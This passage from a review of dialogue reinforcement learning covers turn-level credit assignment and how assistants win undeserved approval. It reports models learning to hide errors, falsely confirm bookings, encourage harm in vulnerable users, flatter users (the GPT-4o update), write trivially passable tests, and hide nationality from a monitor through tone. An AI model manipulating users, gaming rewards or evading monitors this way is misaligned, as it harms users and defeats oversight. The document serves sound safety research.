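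Lee and colleagues used the rewards to train Llama-2 with PPO, scoring each reply separately. They then recruited 300 crowdworkers, who read conversation histories with candidate replies and marked which replies met each of eight criteria. The table shows the results on four of the criteria.

| Reward used in training | Positive | Would use again | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-2) | 26.7% | 28.0% | 24.3% | 80.3% |
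| Final scores only | 16.3% | 11.3% | 18.0% | 69.0% |
| Facial expressions only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 19.3% | 90.0% |
| Both (GELI) | 44.3% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 80.7% |

Training on the decomposed final scores alone made the model worse on all eight criteria. Lee and colleagues observe that these turn rewards often stayed close to their average, which leaves little signal to learn from. One sample reply from this model was mostly fillers such as "like" and "um". Adding the facial labels more than tripled the variance of the rewards, and the resulting model clearly beat the original on six criteria and roughly matched it on the other two.

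The crowdworkers judged single replies, and nobody held a whole conversation with the trained models, so we don't know whether GELI would raise the final scores it learned from. The crowdworkers found the real participants' replies positive only 16.3% of the time, less often than the original Llama-2's. Transcribed speech full of "uh huh" reads badly even if it was pleasant to hear, so the crowdworkers, who read the replies, used a different standard from the participants who heard them. Each reward model and dialogue model was trained only once.

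### Asking a language model to divide the score

GELI needs someone to decide how a facial expression translates into a reward. Its successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), leaves this judgement to o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o3-mini gets the transcript and the final score, and is told to give each of one speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero score so that they add up to the final score. A small text-only reward model then learns to predict these turn scores, and PPO uses it to train Llama-2 as before.

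Least squares bases the split on which utterances tend to go with high scores across many conversations, whereas o3-mini processes one conversation at a time and has to rely on what it learned in training about how people react. It can identify that a thorough answer was useful only because of an earlier question, but it can also produce a plausible explanation for a score that depended mostly on the listener's mood.

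In a second version, the transcript also includes short descriptions of the listener's reactions. These cover vocal features such as pitch and loudness, as well as gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. o3-mini gives the question a neutral or slightly positive score without the reactions and a clearly negative one with them, possibly because the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable.

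The turn scores from both versions add up to within about 5 points of the final score, compared with 13 for GELI. But the prompt included the final score, and turn scores can add up to nearly the right total even if the wrong turns get the credit. GELI's rewards were 0.063 higher for turns that drew a positive expression than for other turns. The difference was 0.012 for the new version with reactions and roughly zero for the one without.

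Another 300 crowdworkers compared the trained models on 150 samples from CANDOR:

| Reward used in training | Positive | Would use again | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-2) | 22.0% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 94.3% |
| GELI | 25.7% | 23.3% | 19.3% | 87.0% |
| o3-mini, text only | 25.3% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 93.7% |
| o3-mini, text and reactions | 23.3% | 21.3% | 21.7% | 94.7% |

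One of the two new versions came first on six of nine criteria. GELI scored higher on emotional connection, reuse and positivity, the last of which is closest to the score that all these models learned from. Most of the gaps between GELI and the new versions are only a few points, and they again come from single training runs. The new versions mainly avoided GELI's loss of sensibleness and fluency. In a test on emotional support conversations, however, the version with reactions produced sensible replies 77% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model.

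*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* makes a reasonable case that a language model can replace a hand-designed rule for interpreting reactions, but acknowledges that small changes to the prompt can change the turn scores considerably. A developer could check this by having the model divide the same final scores among the turns several times, with the prompt worded differently each time.

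### Reactions in the next message

In a text conversation, the user's next message often shows how the last reply went. A user who answers a clarifying question has at least understood it, while "That isn't what I asked" signals a problem with the reply. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use these reactions to assign credit to the preceding reply. Their method, FACA, trains customer-service assistants that can look up and change records.

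The final reward is 1 if the assistant completed the task and 0 if it didn't, which is checked against a database rather than by asking the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulates the user and writes each message with a note, hidden from the assistant, on what the user is doing. Confirming a proposal, giving requested information or closing the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1, and vague messages count as 0.

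FACA compares eight attempts at the same task. It standardises the final rewards across the group, as GRPO does, and standardises the reactions across the attempts that reached the same turn number. The credit for everything the assistant did between two user messages is then

credit = standardised final reward + 0.5 · standardised reaction

The reactions can differ even when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so the assistant can still learn from those groups. Such groups made up 39% of the total for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

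Zhao and colleagues trained each model three times on airline and retail tasks and tested it in nine domains. Compared with training on the final reward alone, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one, though some retail results fell. Much of the gain came from telephone support, where the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84% on one benchmark and from 51% to 83% on another. In these tasks, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message is good evidence of whether the last instruction worked. In other tasks, the user may never see whether the assistant changed the right record.

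An ablation on the smaller model tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered:

| Reaction credit | Success, all nine domains | Success, telephone support |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the turn just before the reaction | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomised | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

The benefit disappears when the reactions are random or taken from the wrong turn, so giving turns different credit isn't enough to produce it. Each row is a single run, but the gap in telephone support is large.

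FACA changes the objective, as Zhao and colleagues state. Between two policies that complete equally many tasks, it favours the one whose users react more cooperatively. An unnecessary question earns +1 if the user answers it, and a correct refusal earns −1 if the user objects. Limiting the weight to 0.5 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Real users also don't attach private notes to their messages, so a developer would have to infer their reactions from the messages alone, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

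### Changes in a simulated user's state

A simulator can also report directly how the user's state changes. In *EIBench*, it scores how upset and how willing to engage the user is after every reply. The benchmark's training method uses the improvement at each turn, rₜ, to adjust the credit that GRPO gives the whole conversation:

credit at turn t = GRPO credit + 15 · ( rₜ − average of r over the conversation )

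Subtracting the average is called centring. It makes the adjustments add up to zero over the conversation, so one turn can gain credit only if others lose it. The ablation used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a scale where 0 means the user ends up as they started and 100 means the conversation reached its target.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final reward only | −4.9 |
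| Final reward and turn changes, not centred | +10.0 |
| Final reward and centred turn changes | +22.4 |

Using turn changes as rewards helped a great deal, and centring them helped further. *EIBench* explains that without centring, the average improvement acts as a second reward for the whole conversation and interferes with the first. The fully trained model scored lower, at +16.6, when another language model played the user, so part of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training. In a separate comparison, people's ranking of 15 existing models agreed fairly well with the simulator's (rank correlation 0.82), but the trained model wasn't among them.

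*EIBench* describes centring as redistributing credit without changing the signal from the outcome. Centring keeps a conversation's total credit the same, but it can still change which opening the training favours, so it lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping gives. Suppose immediate advice improves the user's state by 3 points and the next reply by another 3. In a second conversation, a clarifying question worsens the user's state by 2 points and the next answer improves it by 8. Both users end up 6 points better off, an average of 3 per turn. With improvements divided by 100, as in the benchmark, the advice gets an adjustment of 0 and the question gets 15 · (−0.02 − 0.03) = −0.75. The answer after the question gets +0.75, but that doesn't make the assistant more likely to ask the question.

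MICA, Zhang and colleagues' method for emotional support, calculates a reward for each turn directly instead of splitting a separate final label. After every reply, a judge model updates three numbers that represent the user's remaining needs for understanding, emotional comfort and encouragement to act. The turn reward is the decrease in these numbers' distance from zero. The undiscounted sum of the turn rewards is the total progress over the conversation, which the GRPO baseline received as its conversation reward.

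MICA then mixes two signals in equal parts. One is the immediate reward for a reply, standardised over all turns in a group of conversations. The other is the discounted sum of that reward and all later ones, standardised over replies at the same turn number. The sum lets a reply get credit for later progress, such as when a question helps only two turns later. The immediate reward gives extra weight to immediate progress, so the mixture no longer corresponds exactly to total progress.

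In the ablation, the mixture did better than either part on EMPA, the emotional support benchmark:

| Model | Immediate reward only | Sum of rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 38.5 | 36.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

Replacing the judge with either of two other language models changed the average EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. The judges assigned different amounts of progress but largely agreed on its direction. This makes an error specific to one judge less likely, though all three could be wrong in the same way about what comforts people.

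The balance between the two signals also affected conversation length. The Qwen2.5 model's test conversations averaged about 27 turns with only the immediate reward and about 32 with only the sum. Zhang and colleagues consider the longer conversations desirable because emotional support often takes time. But the model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 test cases with only the immediate reward and just 8.4 with only the sum, compared with 9.0 with equal weights.

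## Influence on the person who gives the label

Credit assignment divides the final score among the turns, but it can't show whether the assistant deserved that score. A developer can therefore divide the score correctly and still reward a reply that only made the user easier to please.

### Three routes to undeserved approval

Suppose a user's slow laptop has a failing hard drive, and the assistant never finds out. The assistant can still get a thumbs-up by changing what the user wants, what they believe about the result, or how they feel at the end.

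| What changes | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The assistant persuades the user that speed hardly matters | The user's original request |
| What the user believes about the result | The assistant claims that the laptop will be fast after a restart | The restart |
| The user's mood at the end | The assistant pays the user a compliment just before the rating | The user's rating a day later |

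Collecting the label a day later would expose the false claim and let the good mood fade, but a user who has stopped caring about speed will be just as satisfied. These kinds of influence can also overlap, since a false reassurance may improve the user's mood.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

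1. The current model talks to simulated users in a wide range of situations.
2. After each reply, another language model predicts how the user would rate it from 1 to 10.
3. The developers combine these ratings into one score per conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes every reply in the first group more likely and every reply in the second group less likely.

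For the last step, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies. The experiment had four environments:

| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a harmful temptation, such as gambling | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | 2 | To hide the error |
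| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their political views | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In booking-assistance, the model claimed the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

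The set-up encouraged the assistant to hide the error. Its instructions said that users can't see error messages, and the rating model's instructions said that the user doesn't like errors. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the situations are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. The more informative finding is that training overcame the model's earlier safety training even though new replies came only from random sampling. The same kind of harm appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024, so the results don't show how often today's systems would behave this way.

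The false booking confirmation clearly changes what users believe about the result. In action-advice, the model comes closer to changing what users want, because the user starts out undecided. The simulated users in therapy-talk and political-questions already wanted agreement, so the model didn't have to change them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They use "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values.

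### What the simulated users rated

The rating model is instructed to rate only the latest reply. Williams and colleagues add up a conversation's ratings in one appendix and average them in another. The two calculations rank conversations of equal length in the same order.

In the two-turn environments, the procedure gives both replies the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down, much like an approval label. But the simulated user rates the first reply before seeing the second, and never judges the whole conversation. An early objection therefore still lowers the combined score, which makes it closer to real-time reward than to final reward.

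In the one-turn environments, a rating of the reply is also a rating of the whole conversation, so these environments can't show how a model learns to prepare for a later rating. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They think their training method was too weak for longer conversations. The study shows that a model can learn to deceive and manipulate from exploitable ratings, but it doesn't measure the effect of a single label at the end of a conversation.

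### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of users in therapy-talk. Vulnerable users, described in notes from earlier sessions as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The other users, described as independent, gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it.

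Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give the others appropriate advice. It gets more approval by treating the two groups differently than by treating everyone alike. If the model can distinguish the groups, making the vulnerable group smaller reduces the number of training examples but not the approval gained from manipulating each member.

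In tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model also learned to target them when the notes didn't mention gullibility and the only clue was their favourite colour. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

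Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to prevent this kind of harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the examples. The safety data came from general collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. These collections may not have covered the situations in which manipulation earned approval.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

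The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated their effect.

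These ratings were for individual responses, not whole conversations. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as feedback on ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's longer account likewise describes training as rating the responses that a model writes to a prompt. The episode is therefore evidence about approval of individual replies in a real product, but it doesn't show whether users would have rated entire conversations more critically.

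OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The company compared the new model with the old one in a small live test, using measures such as thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage. Users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals. If a model has learned to flatter people into approving, testing it with more approval ratings will tend to make it look successful.

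### Better credit for an early manipulation

Credit assignment can help a model learn to open with manipulation, just as it can help the model learn to ask a useful question. Suppose a laptop needs only a simple fix. At turn 1, the assistant either describes the problem accurately or falsely warns that the user's files are in danger. At turn 2, it gives the same advice either way. The false warning worries the user at first, but their relief at the end raises the chance of approval from 0.50 to 0.60.

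If the assistant uses each opening half the time, the average approval is 0.55, and the false warning has an advantage of +0.05. With equal credit for every turn, the difference of 0.10 between the openings reaches two standard errors after about 196 conversations per opening. An accurate critic can assign +0.05 to the warning in a single conversation, just as it can assign +0.15 to the clarifying question. Neither figure measures whether the reply helped the user or only made them more grateful.

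Training on only the last reply, or on users' immediate reactions, would avoid rewarding the warning but could also fail to reward the useful question.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without credit for later rewards. In its programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid and correct tests and another for code that passed. Both training methods used these two rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the first step credit for the second reward, while the alternative gave each step credit only for its own.

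With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. It earned more measured reward than the alternative, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The model used its first step to make the later evaluation easier, and an assistant might similarly use the start of a conversation to make the user easier to satisfy.

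The experiment had only two steps and no user. The developers also instructed the model to program badly at first, because it already solved most tasks too well to leave room for improvement. They suspect the instruction affected what the model tried during training.

### Asking after the consequences are known

A false promise is much less useful for winning approval if the user gives the label after discovering the truth. *RLHS* tests this idea in a simulated shop. The assistant knows the features of three products, while the user knows only what the assistant reveals. The user has a requirement, such as an 8K television, and can buy one product or none.

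The true result is −1 if the product fails the requirement and 0 if the user buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, the result is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid. The user's satisfaction doesn't affect the result.

Llama-3.1-70B played the users and judged pairs of interactions, either before or after seeing whether the product met the requirement. When it judged before seeing this, satisfaction rose during training but the true result fell below zero. One model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When it judged afterwards, satisfaction and the true result both improved.

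The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 paid participants. Each participant chose questions from a menu, received prewritten answers from one of the models and decided whether to buy. Participants then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met their assigned requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
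|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who would return the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the two models nearly the same first rating, although one was much better for its users. They gave this rating at the end of the interaction, as they would an approval label. However, their feedback was used only to evaluate the models, and all the training feedback came from Llama.

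Simulation lets a developer use this method without waiting or exposing people to bad advice. *RLHS* generates the outcome with a model that doesn't receive the assistant's claims. The claims can still affect what the user buys, but not what happens after the purchase. Training with an inaccurate simulator therefore wouldn't reward the assistant for lying about the outcome, although it could still reward bad recommendations.

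The shop simulation takes its facts from a table of product features. A conversation about whether to leave a job has no such table, and its consequences may take years to appear. *RLHS* notes that processes with several stages may need a more adaptive simulation. A developer who asks real users again later will also get fewer answers, and the people who reply may not be typical.

The shop experiment tested only false beliefs about the result, so it doesn't show whether later feedback also corrects for a temporary mood.

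### Asking an independent rater

Someone who didn't take part in the conversation might notice that the assistant encouraged a user to gamble, even if the user liked the answer. Williams and colleagues tested independent review as a remedy. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before they could be used for training.

One version of the filter used a simple question about harm, another a detailed list of principles, and a third a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere, and combining their advantages didn't reliably help.

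In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge found this harder to recognise, even though it could see the error and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

Filtering failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions, where the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained. A judge can be right about most conversations and still leave examples that teach the model the wrong general rule.

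Independent raters have one advantage over users. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. But it can still learn what persuades raters in general. Their paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead external raters about answers to factual and programming questions.

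To use an independent rater's label instead of the user's, a developer also has to pay someone, or run another model, to read the conversations. The rater may not know what the user needs, as the disagreements between users and readers in Chu and colleagues' study suggest. Replacing the user's label may therefore discard users' honest disagreements with the rater as well as the effects of manipulation.

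### Combining early and late judgements

*RLHS* reports ratings from before and after participants knew the result, and the two are more informative together than either is alone. The average rating fell by 1.09 points for the model trained on immediate feedback but hardly changed for the other model. A developer could treat a large drop as a warning that users had expected too much.

A 10% weight on the later rating would have been enough to lead a developer to choose the better of these two models. With the other 90% on the first rating, the model trained on immediate feedback scores 3.63 and the other scores 3.69. But this only compares two finished models. *RLHS* doesn't train a model on the combined rating, so a 10% weight might not prevent the problem from developing during training.

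After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced that it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction gets much more weight. The announcement doesn't include results from that change.

A stricter rule would reward the model only if the user approves both at the end of the conversation and after learning the result. This would remove the reward for a promise that the user later finds to be false. But the developer would lose many labels. If one user in ten gives the first label and a third of those users give the second, only about 3% of conversations have both.

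This rule wouldn't protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, because the system influences him before he gives either label. Asking users at the start what they want, and later checking the result against their answer, would protect him. But like initial reward, it would also penalize the coin lesson.

### Approving each reply in advance

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove the reward for preparing a later manipulation. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a reply by its immediate reward plus the value of everything that may follow:

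r(s, a) + γ · V(next state)

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term with an overseer's forecast:

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the reply will be later. In the laptop example, an expert could approve the clarifying question because the answer will probably help to find the fault. Training would reward the question immediately, and the user's eventual thumbs-up wouldn't change that reward. The false warning would be rewarded only if the expert mistakenly approved of it, and the relief it causes later wouldn't count.

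Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the training incentive to control later states and rewards. Their second language-model experiment uses loan applications. The model must first rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, but nationality predicts it every time. The model can therefore get more reward by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

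With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this through tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect on the decision. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward, but about as high as possible without using nationality.

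The source of the approval matters. Farquhar and colleagues also tried calculating approval from outcomes. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and measured how well its decision turned out. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that influenced the fixed copy still received more approval.

REFUEL, CollabLLM and IterPO resemble this failed version because they all score a reply by how conversations turn out. A model trained this way can learn to ask questions that experts undervalue, but it can also learn manipulation that experts don't notice. MONA reduces that risk by giving up some of the benefit.

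If the overseer thinks that assistants should always answer immediately, MONA will discourage useful questions, just as ordinary reply-level ratings would. The developer could use the final labels to correct the overseer's forecasts, but the more closely those forecasts follow the labels, the closer training comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent a single flattering reply from winning approval. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that reply. They describe later feedback of the kind used in *RLHS* as a remedy for sycophancy within a single step, but argue that outcome-based feedback leaves room for manipulation over several steps. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the models of that time, because it might reduce performance. Their experiments cover programming, loans and a simple grid world,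 so they don't show how well overseers could predict the value of replies to real users.

### Auditing conversations with high approval

A developer could also audit a sample of approved conversations without using the results as a reward. This helps only if the sample includes manipulative conversations and the auditor recognises them.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and always approve, while 60% of the others approve. About 3.3% of approved conversations would come from vulnerable users. A random sample of 50 approved conversations would include no vulnerable users 19% of the time, compared with 36% for a sample of all conversations. Sampling only approved conversations makes vulnerable users a little easier to find, but the label is the same whether a user was manipulated or satisfied.

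Repeating a request with one detail changed can reveal more about whether a model treats some users differently. Williams and colleagues gave the same model two nearly identical requests, with different notes about the user's character. It gave appropriate advice in one case and harmful encouragement in the other. Farquhar and colleagues similarly changed the nationality in a loan application. An auditor has to choose the right detail, though, and the test is much harder when the model identifies vulnerable users from their behaviour over several turns.

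General safety tests can miss selective harm. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users had scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity that were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations from situations like those in the training data, though usually only the developer can do this. Their model judges detected overt encouragement of harm fairly well but often missed subtle steering in the booking and advice tasks.

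The therapy model's written reasoning was also unreliable. When the researchers asked it to explain its plan before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor who accepted those explanations could mistake manipulation for concern.

An audit must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user data. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user metrics look good.
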